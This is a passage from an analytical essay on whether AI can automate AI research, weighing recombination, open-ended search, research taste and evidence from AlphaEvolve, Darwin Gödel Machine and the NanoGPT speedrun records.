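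Even this measure depends on which parts are treated as basic. A new functional group is an arrangement of carbon, nitrogen and other familiar atoms, so someone who treats atoms as the basic parts can raise Teng's 79% to 100% without examining any drugs.

With primitives that small, "recombination" describes solving a problem that takes a century as well as one that takes an afternoon, so the word doesn't help predict which problems a model will solve.

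The sceptics' argument was appealing largely because it switched between small and large primitives, and defenders of the reply can make the same mistake in reverse. They may use small primitives to show that Einstein's work was recombination, then point out that models are good at combining whole published methods, and conclude that models can do what Einstein did. To avoid this, they have to name the primitives first and use the same ones for people and machines. Some machine learning records make this practical, such as those from speedruns, which are public contests to train a small model as fast as possible.

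### Which combinations are worth trying

Inventors clearly don't pick combinations at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that a random search among 10,000 codes would repeat a combination about once in 10,000 attempts. But about 40% of patents reuse a combination from an earlier patent.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) studied which combinations do well in science. They took every pair of journals cited together in any of 17.9 million research papers and compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if all citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and together with *Life Sciences* far less often.

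They then sorted the papers by whether a paper's typical pairing was more common than in the median paper, and by whether its most unusual pairings were rarer than chance would predict. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers published in the 1990s.

| | Typical pairing very common | Typical pairing less common |
|---|---|---|
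| Some pairings rarer than chance | 9.11 | 5.33 |
| No pairings rarer than chance | 5.82 | 2.05 |

Uzzi and colleagues found that, across fields and decades, papers did best when they mostly cited familiar combinations of earlier work and added a few unusual ones. Papers with unusual combinations but no conventional core did hardly better than average. This is a correlation, and it may arise because authors who know their field well both cite it conventionally and write better papers.

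Li, Lin and Wu are more sceptical about combination. In *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (2024), they argue that a breakthrough usually replaces an older idea by doing the same job better. A light bulb makes a candle unnecessary, so nobody would combine the two. Ideas that do different jobs can be combined, but the product rarely replaces either of them. Their example is a microwave oven with a built-in television, which is inventive and perhaps useful but would not become the standard oven or television.

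They tested this on 34.8 million journal articles from 1900 to 2010. For each article they measured the distance between the two most dissimilar research fields in its references. They compared this span with the disruption index, which reflects whether later papers cite the article alone or along with its sources:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 20, D is 0.4. The 2025 follow-up gives Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a score of 0.96 and the 2001 draft of the human genome −0.005.

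Li and colleagues found that articles drawing on a wider span of fields were less disruptive in every discipline, period and team size. They also compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers, and those whose span of fields widened became less disruptive. Disruptive articles tended to compete with work in their own field. In 48% of cases, the article and its most influential reference shared a research field, 24 times as often as random pairing would produce.

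Some of this may result from how the index is calculated. When a paper adds references from another field, later papers are more likely to share one of them, which moves papers from a to b and lowers D even if the idea is unchanged. The study also measures how far apart the cited fields are, not whether the authors combined anything. Watson and Crick's discovery combined X-ray evidence, known ratios between the chemical bases and a model-building method that Linus Pauling had made famous, and it also displaced Pauling's own proposed structure. In the follow-up, which covers 49 million works, Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination but criticize the idea that combining more widely gives better results.

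*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, by Kaplan and Vakili, also supports that narrower criticism. They analysed the text of 2,384 nanotechnology patents to find the ones that started new topics. These came more often from searching within a field than from combining distant fields. One explanation is that an inventor has to know a subject closely to notice where its accepted ideas fail.

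The conflict with Uzzi's results is partly about what counts as success, since a paper can collect many citations from people who find it useful but still hold the old theory. An AI model that has read every field has an obvious advantage in finding distant pairs, as Gwern's proposed background search would do. If Li and colleagues are right, breakthroughs more often require seeing what is wrong with the leading idea in one field and finding something better. Their data come from human papers, so they can't show whether models are able to do this.

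### A model in which full automation ends discovery

AI's capacity for new research could be limited even if all new ideas are combinations. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 economic model, makes that assumption and treats AI as an aid to combining ideas. It predicts that if AI performed every research task, companies would stop combining distant ideas and knowledge would stop growing.

In the basic version, a company chooses the distance d between the ideas it will try to combine. The chance of success is exp(−βd/λ), so distant combinations fail more often, and a larger λ, the power of AI in research, makes them fail less. A success is worth d^η, where η is between 0 and 1, so distant combinations also pay more. Multiplying the chance by the payoff and finding the maximum gives the best distance:

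d* = ηλ/β

More powerful AI therefore leads companies to attempt more distant combinations. The limit comes from the definition of that power:

λ = m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1−κ)

Here m is the productivity of AI, α is the share of research tasks it performs, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.6, the part of the formula that depends on α rises to 0.51 when AI does 60% of the tasks, then falls to 0.37 at 90% and 0.16 at 99%. At 100%, the last factor is zero, so λ and the best distance are also zero, no matter how productive the AI is.

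The collapse is therefore an assumption of the model. The last factor represents two worries. One is the streetlight effect, in which AI directs research towards areas where data is already plentiful. The other is that companies using similar models will get similar suggestions and duplicate each other's work. Both are plausible reasons for AI's usefulness to decline as it takes over more tasks, but neither implies that its usefulness falls to zero. A formula that levelled off above zero would represent the same worries without predicting the end of discovery. Some of the evidence cited for the streetlight effect is also unreliable. It includes a 2024 paper on materials science by Aidan Toner-Rodgers. In 2025 MIT, where he had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

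A fuller version adds competition. AI also helps a company's rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before another replaces it, which makes long, risky projects less attractive. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes in a footnote that competition alone never reduces the distance to zero.

This version also needs further assumptions to guarantee steady growth. Research must employ only a small part of the workforce, and the price of AI must rise in step with the stock of knowledge. A distant success must also open up enough further inventions to make up for its difficulty (θ > β/λ, where θ is a constant below 1). As automation approaches 100%, λ approaches zero and β/λ grows without limit, so this last condition eventually fails, and the proof of steady growth does not cover a fully automated economy.

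The model's less dramatic prediction is more useful: some automation extends the reach of research, and too much reduces it. Whether too much automation has this effect depends on how similar the ideas of different AI systems are, and on whether anyone corrects for that similarity. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, expects the same narrowing but thinks it could later help. When models restate the work of many fields in similar language, ideas move more easily between fields, and distant combinations become easier to make. Ghafouri expects this recovery only if people select and rework what the models produce instead of accepting it as is. The framework is theoretical and includes no measurements of its own. Both it and the economic model depend on the assumption that people will remain better than AI at providing variety.

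### What is left of the reply

The reply does show that listing where a result's parts came from isn't enough to prove the result unoriginal, because by that test the transformer and the double helix would be unoriginal too. Heninger could still answer that a few human achievements, such as the grammar of Nicaraguan Sign Language, can't be traced to earlier parts. But if those are the only exceptions, an AI limited to recombination could still do nearly everything that patents and scientific papers record.

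The reply gives much weaker grounds for optimism. Humans made discoveries by combining existing ideas and discarding almost all of the combinations, and the history of combination doesn't show that models can do the discarding. A model could in principle do it with research taste or cheap experiments, and each can partly substitute for the other. If one in a thousand of a model's ideas is good and a test costs a dollar, each success costs about a thousand dollars, and the model hardly needs taste. If each test is a training run that costs a million dollars, each success costs about a billion.

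## The view that frontier machine learning is an open-ended search

A lab can make up for a model's poor taste with tests that take little compute, but only if those tests show which ideas are good. For example, a lab can measure whether a change speeds up training, but that doesn't show whether faster training was the right thing to work on. Some people think this gap between what tests show and which ideas are worth pursuing determines how far AI can go in machine learning research, whether or not models only recombine existing methods.

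When someone supplies the score, the task has a simple form. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes it as

p* = argmax V(p), for p in P

P is the set of candidate programs, V gives each program a score, and p* is the program with the highest score. Finding p* may be extremely hard, but researchers know what they are looking for. In an open-ended search, they have no V, or only a stand-in that may turn out to be wrong. The same paper points out that clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack an easy and clear way to score results. Every machine learning training run produces numbers, but at the frontier researchers also have to decide which numbers matter.

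### How a fixed objective can mislead

A score can lead a search astray even when it measures the goal correctly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls problems where this happens deceptive and compares them to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards, so a search that keeps only improvements would never do it.

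Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. They tested it on small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. It works as follows:

1. Run each network and record its behaviour, which in the maze means the place where the robot finishes.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours (μ₁ to μₖ) among the current networks and an archive of earlier ones. The network's score is its average distance from them:

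   ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

3. If the score is above a set threshold, add the network to the archive.
4. Let the highest-scoring networks reproduce with small random changes, and start again.

Distance in the maze is the squared straight-line distance between finishing points. If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that finishes 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200, so its network is far more likely to reproduce, even if it ended up further from the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop the search.

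Lehman and Stanley compared this with a version of the same algorithm that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, and with another that chose parents at random. They ran each method 40 times per maze. In the hard maze, dead ends run close to the exit, and the route out first leads away from it.

| Reward | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
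| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| None (random choice) | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked but took about three times as many trials as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance.

Novelty search struggles when there are too many useless ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space, where almost any finishing point was new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Machine learning also has many useless kinds of novelty, since anyone can train endless networks that differ from earlier ones in ways nobody cares about.

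Lehman and Stanley also had to choose which differences counted as novel. They compared where the robots finished, which also determines whether a robot has solved the maze. They acknowledge that this choice needs care. Novelty search therefore doesn't need a score that points towards the goal, but somebody still has to judge which kinds of novelty are relevant.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

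In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) try to separate interesting novelty from mere difference. They define a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as programs or scientific papers. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts what item number T will be like. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ ] means its average over chance. The system is novel if

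∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, however much the observer has seen, and whichever future item we pick, some later item will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future item easier to predict. Someone who read machine learning papers until 2019 would have a better idea of what 2020 would bring than someone who stopped in 2015. Novelty means that later items are harder to predict from the same history, so the person who stopped in 2015 would probably find the papers of 2020 harder to predict than those of 2016, and those of 2025 harder still.

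A television showing static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that it is static, and nothing shown later is harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to random channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the second condition because earlier channels give no clue to the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them, but the system could be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering.

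One of their examples complicates the wider argument. They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. AlphaGo trained against itself, so its opponent kept improving, but the rules for winning never changed. A system can therefore produce endless learnable surprises under a fixed measure of success. People who call frontier machine learning open-ended usually make the stronger claim that researchers have no settled measure of success, and the argument about research taste depends on that claim.

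Hughes and colleagues do not consider current language models open-ended. Developers train them on a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model that collection would eventually find nothing new in their output. This resembles Heninger's span argument, but Hughes and colleagues think models could get past this limit because the text a model works from can keep changing. With some outside check on validity, a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in an open-ended way. They think the components needed for this already exist.

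A system can also stop producing surprises. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA began to plateau after about a month of training. For progress to continue, its developers would have needed a richer world and a more capable agent.

### When machine learning changed its target

For much of the 2010s, researchers who worked on language usually picked one task, such as translation, and trained a system to do it. They knew they had made progress when the system beat the previous best score.

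In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which it had trained only to predict text from the web. When OpenAI's researchers prompted it to translate English into French, it scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Transformers built for translation had already scored above 40. A lab that chose its projects by translation score would have dropped GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers were more interested that one model could do a little of many tasks without special training for any of them. The next year they released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. General pre-training then became the normal way to start building a language system.

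GPT-2's development resembles the hard maze in that the path to better translation passed through a model that translated badly. But this search had a score. Researchers had long measured how well models predict text, and GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight prediction benchmarks that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's key judgement was to pursue this score, which most of the field considered less important.

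Afterwards, prediction error was a fixed target again. Labs spent years reducing it, and it fell fairly predictably as they added data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A small group of people changed the target once, and this led to a huge amount of ordinary optimisation.

Other targets have since stopped being useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that AI now matches people on long-standing tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding, and that lasting benchmarks have become difficult to create. New tests can also favour different models. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group based mainly at Cambridge, compare two coding benchmarks from 2026. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which rewrites its tasks so that models can't rely on memory, while Claude does better on FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough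 to merge into a real project. A lab can work on raising either score, but it can't use the scores themselves to decide which one to pursue.

### Agents that keep an archive

Optimists see novelty search as a method that AI agents could follow. If an agent has to go through worse results to reach a good one, it should keep some of the worse ones. By running experiments and storing varied results, it could get well beyond the material it started with.

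*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Google DeepMind system of the same name, a successor to FunSearch. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve then selects some of the better programs found so far and has a language model write altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the higher-scoring ones become material for the next round.

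In most of this work, the programs searched for an answer instead of stating one directly. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched through millions of candidates. Broad searches tended to do well at first, and procedures that made fine adjustments could replace them later.

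AlphaEvolve adds new results to its model's input as it searches, but its evaluator stays the same. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system excels when it has a smooth score to optimize and sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. They started with one coding agent, a language model with frozen weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, their program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

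After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, another coding test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a program that discarded every agent that did worse than its parent would not have produced it. The improvements also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

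Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, and it did worse. But that version always built on its latest working agent, even if that agent was bad. The comparison shows that an archive is better than being unable to return to earlier agents, but not that it is better than the obvious alternative of always building on the best agent so far.

The Darwin Gödel Machine explores in an open-ended way, but its coding tests and its rules for choosing parents and keeping agents are fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the tasks along with the agents in future, so that a single objective no longer constrains the search.

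Archive searches may also explore less than their results suggest. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems that, like AlphaEvolve, use language models to evolve programs. They had a language model classify every edit and checked a sample against human labels. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score but much less common. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

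They then took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. Most of what the later rounds achieved in those runs could have come from ordinary tuning. This doesn't rule out real discoveries earlier in a run. The runs were also short, at 100 steps each, while AlphaEvolve typically draws on thousands of model samples. Still, a rising score and a full archive are poor evidence that an agent has found anything structurally new.

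Iacob and colleagues went further and let the evaluator change. With a fixed evaluation, their search stalled because all the strong candidates looked about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps an AI evaluator fixed for a while, then replaces it with a challenger if one is reliably better at judging real examples with known answers. The program then deletes the old evaluator's scores so that they don't keep influencing the search.

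They used it to evolve agents that write research papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from one of these agents, compared with 21.8% from an agent evolved under a fixed evaluator with a similar budget. Approval from AI reviewers is weak evidence of good research, and one of the four reviewers came from the same system. The known answers also limit how far the target can move. Iacob and colleagues accept that their evaluation is tied to what those answers can already measure, and they hope to add richer goals.

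### Research taste as the bottleneck

The pessimistic conclusion starts from the fact that people gave each of these systems a score or a set of known answers for judging which items in its archive deserved more work. An archive helps only if the agent can make that judgment.

Producing the score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. The difference is probably that mathematicians mainly use AlphaEvolve to find objects that do well on some numerical property, so they often have a number to improve from the start. Experts who lack such a number may learn what they want only after seeing what AlphaEvolve does with their first attempt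 at describing it.

Jack Clark's essay on automating AI research argues that most progress doesn't need great insights. One reader replied that models might soon do much of the work of junior researchers but would still lack the creativity to pick directions and put together a long-term research agenda. In that case, the reader expected only a modest overall speedup. Clark answered that he was also unsure about this boundary between engineering and invention, and that there was little evidence of paradigm-shifting insights from AI. But he thought better engineering alone would still have large effects, such as companies that move faster with fewer people.

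The reader then predicted that models would help most in the mathematical parts of machine learning, such as designing optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, because ideas from distant fields like statistical physics are useful there. The reader expected them to help less with choosing training data, which still depends heavily on taste. Labs could check this by comparing their progress in the two areas, which makes it more informative than a general claim that AI lacks creativity.

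In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid. They plan to repeat open-ended tests regularly. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote. This result shows a gap, but it will take later rounds to show whether the gap is growing.

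An earlier essay on the same site, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains why such a gap could hold back the whole field. It appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 80% of the work a hundred times faster, the work as a whole would go about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the overall speedup above 5 times, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

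The calculation assumes that the slow part stays the same size. But it may shrink where experiments need few resources, because a lab can try two ideas instead of choosing between them.

### Whether any research can be written as a score

One objection to this view is that open-ended research is just optimisation with a complicated score. If the score is how useful other researchers will find a result in ten years, then everyone who does research is trying to maximise it, and machine learning has a fixed target.

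We can define a score for how useful a result will be in ten years, but it can't guide a search now because it won't be available until then. AlphaEvolve works because its evaluator can score candidates while the search is running. A researcher who wants to maximise usefulness in ten years has to rely on a substitute available now, such as a benchmark result, which can be deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. GPT-2's translation score is an example. It is therefore more useful to distinguish research tasks by how soon, how easily and how reliably they can be scored, and they fall along a range.

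The reader who replied to Clark also argued that creativity is a very powerful shortcut through the huge space of possible research. The reader was anticipating the objection that a lab with enough computing power could simply search and would not need taste. Suppose a project involves ten decisions with ten options each, which makes 10 billion possible projects. A researcher who can rule out eight of the ten options at every step has only 1,024 left. If each project costs $1,000 to try, trying all 10 billion costs $10 trillion, while trying the remaining 1,024 costs about $1 million.

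On this view, taste is a way of searching efficiently. Models clearly have some taste, and the question is how much. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands from larger ones. AlphaEvolve had other advantages, including more feedback in its prompts, but the larger models also helped.

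They also tested how far extra attempts can replace a better model. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it cost roughly 15 to 30 times less per token, so many runs with the cheap model cost less overall. Adding some suggestions from a weaker model could even give better results than using strong models alone, possibly because it added variety. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More searching can make up for weaker judgement up to a limit, which seems to be lower on harder problems.

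This experiment measured judgement about which program to write next when the goal was already clear. A model could be very good at that and still choose poor goals.

### How much laboratory work lacks a fixed target

Much of the work in frontier labs does have a fixed target. Progress in making an existing model faster or cheaper is easy to measure, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that companies already use agents productively for this work. AlphaEvolve's developers have used it to improve data-centre scheduling and the efficiency of language model training. The essay expects quick gains wherever progress is this easy to measure but doubts they will lead to explosive progress across AI research.

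Some work on new abilities also has a target. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the work of Mechanize, a company that supplies reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building each environment to correct a particular failure in a leading model. People choose the target, but mostly by looking at what the model gets wrong. That takes much less taste than founding a new approach, and an agent might well learn to do it.

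Reed argues that labs also depend on the outside world for good targets. If a lab improved its models in isolation, their test scores might keep rising after they had stopped getting more useful. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. More taste inside the lab would not fully solve this, because some of the missing information is about what customers want, which the lab learns only when they use the product. Reed warns that his essay makes bombastic claims. The argument applies better to running a company or designing drones than to machine learning itself, since a lab can find out whether a new optimiser works without asking its customers.

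The larger choices are different. They include OpenAI's decision to judge GPT-2 by the range of tasks it could do instead of the quality of its translations, and the decision to invest in reinforcement learning environments at all. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that the importance of these environments was unclear until they proved useful for models that do more computation while answering. A lab that only pursued the targets of a few years earlier would have had little reason to build many of them.

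Nobody seems to have measured how a lab's work divides between pursuing set targets and choosing new ones. Epoch AI's interviews suggest that most working hours go towards a target that somebody has already set. If agents need people to set their targets, the delay depends on how long each target lasts. Prediction error guided pre-training for years, and if other targets lasted that long, a few people could direct a very large number of agents. If people had to reconsider the target after every surprising result, the agents would spend much of their time waiting.

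## The view that recombination is enough

When a target lasts for years, labs can make a lot of progress without a radical idea. Clark builds on this possibility in his May 2026 essay on automating AI research. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and concludes that it is mostly like building with Lego. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical ideas but may not need them to automate its own development.

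Clark says AI research usually advances when researchers scale up some part of a system that works well, such as the amount of training data, find an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and scale the system up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field. His examples are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network works on each token. The rest of the time, researchers mostly debug systems and rerun old experiments with different settings, and software can already choose which settings to vary.

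To show that AI can do this kind of work, Clark cites a test in which Anthropic's models speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they give a small model further training to improve its benchmark scores. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%.

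Clark concludes that even fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than AI that has new insights. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

The tests support Clark's claim that AI can do the routine work. But his argument also depends on routine work accounting for most progress, and checking this requires a record of where improvements came from.

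### Where 77 speedrun records came from

The NanoGPT speedrun provides such a record. Contestants race to train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its prediction error falls to 3.28, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. The code is public. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 speed records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup.

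In April 2026 a researcher at METR went through the code for every record, with help from the coding tool Claude Code, and classified each one by depth and provenance. Depth is how far from obvious the idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another area | Storing extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
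| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using a library | Halving a cap on the network's output scores |

Provenance is where the core idea came from. Contributors imported an idea if they applied a technique directly from a paper or library. They adapted it if they changed earlier work significantly. For example, one contributor fitted a pattern of skip connections from image-processing networks to a transformer. They invented it if the core idea originated in the speedrun.

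Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Since 31/21 is about 1.5, the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of 1.5. The results by provenance are similarly lopsided:

| Provenance | Speedup | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7× | 1.90 | about 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 1.10 | about 32% |
| Invented | 1.6× | 0.47 | about 13.5% |

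The shares use logarithms because speedups multiply. If one record doubles the speed and another triples it, training becomes 6 times faster, not 5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log(6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6) = log 6.7 + log 3.0 + log 1.6

On a log scale, the three speedups can be expressed as shares of the total. (Their product is 32 instead of 31 because of rounding.) Going from 40 minutes to 20 counts the same as going from 4 to 2. Counting the minutes saved would favour earlier improvements. Muon, for example, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, saving 6.5 minutes, which is more than four times the length of the entire run today.

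So far the figures support Clark. One contributor got a 30% speedup mainly by moving the code to FlexAttention, a newly released library for writing attention operations. The library is sophisticated, but using it took no new research.

However, someone has to produce the ideas that others import. In the first 20 records, contributors were mostly catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention. After that, 33% of the records came from inventions. A frontier lab can still borrow from rivals and universities, but fewer of them are ahead of it, so the later records are probably a better guide to its work.

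Those later inventions were common but mostly small. Muon made training 1.26 times faster, which is about half of the total speedup from inventions on a log scale. The other 19 or so together made it roughly 1.27 times faster, or little more than 1% each on average. A lab that gave up all inventions of this kind would lose a series of small gains and an occasional larger one like Muon.

Muon also had an effect outside the contest. For each layer of a network, an optimizer's proposed change to the weights is a table of numbers, or matrix, which mathematicians can write as

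M = U S Vᵀ

Here U and V describe directions, and S gives the strength of the change in each one. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with something close to U Vᵀ, which makes the strengths roughly equal, so training also uses the weaker directions. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, later used Muon.

Muon is the clearest breakthrough in the speedrun, but it too has older parts. It approximates U Vᵀ with Newton–Schulz iteration, which numerical analysts had used for decades, and applies it to a running average of recent changes, which is also a standard technique. The METR researcher also counted the trick with pairs of tokens as an invention, although it combines an idea from 2017 with more recent work by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Because the 13.5% share for invented ideas includes previously unpublished combinations, it doesn't measure what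 recombination can't do. An AI that was good at combining methods might find some of them.

### The four records with AI contributors

AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records, each with a human co-contributor. All four agents were systems that companies had built specially for machine learning research and optimisation:

- Hiverge improved how the chips share the work and adjusted the skip connections.
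- Locus merged two operations so that the chip didn't have to store an intermediate result.
- Aster made part of the code use the chip's memory more efficiently.
- Station changed the learning-rate schedule and had the model start on shorter texts. It also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) put the speedups from Hiverge and Locus at about 1.2% and 0.9%. The METR researcher rated all four records shallow or moderate and classified their ideas as imported or adapted.

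METR warned against treating this as evidence that agents can't have deep ideas. Four records are very few, and they look much like recent records that people set without agents. We also don't know how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. Even the successes are hard to interpret, because the models may have learned relevant ideas from public code and papers during training.

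### Ideas that become more valuable with scale

A speedrun keeps the model small, so it can't show whether an idea becomes more valuable as models grow. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of its tricks probably won't work on larger models. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the biggest advances in language models have tended to become more valuable as models grow.

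They measured each innovation by how much compute (computing power used in training) it saves. If an old method needs an amount C to reach a certain performance and a new one needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The gain is a function of C, so it can change with scale.

They first took a small transformer and replaced its components, including its optimizer and its way of encoding word order, with older versions one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the main kind of recurrent network before the transformer. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times less, so the improvements partly overlapped.

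They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. At an easy performance level, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute that developers used for leading models in 2023, and added estimates for other changes:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
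|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

Together these come to a gain of about 3,360×, and two changes account for 88% of it. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for only about 11% of the speedrun's gain.

Of the two, the better balance between model size and data fits Clark's account quite well. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the earlier advice partly to experimenting on models that were too small and not counting some of their parameters. The correction was important, but it came from more careful measurement at larger scale, which an agent with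 enough chips seems well able to do.

The transformer is much harder to explain as the result of repeatedly scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. If AI development depends on a change that large every decade or so, small improvements alone won't sustain the historical pace. But the transformer's inventors built it almost entirely from components that had already been published. The transformer is therefore strong evidence that progress needs more than routine engineering, but much weaker evidence that it needs more than recombination.

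Clark can also point out that people only had to invent the transformer once. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over LSTMs at about 77-fold with the compute of 2017, and most of the later increase came from making models larger. They suggest that growth in compute may explain much of what others had counted as a steady flow of new algorithms. For example, they compare a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models with two older designs. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×.

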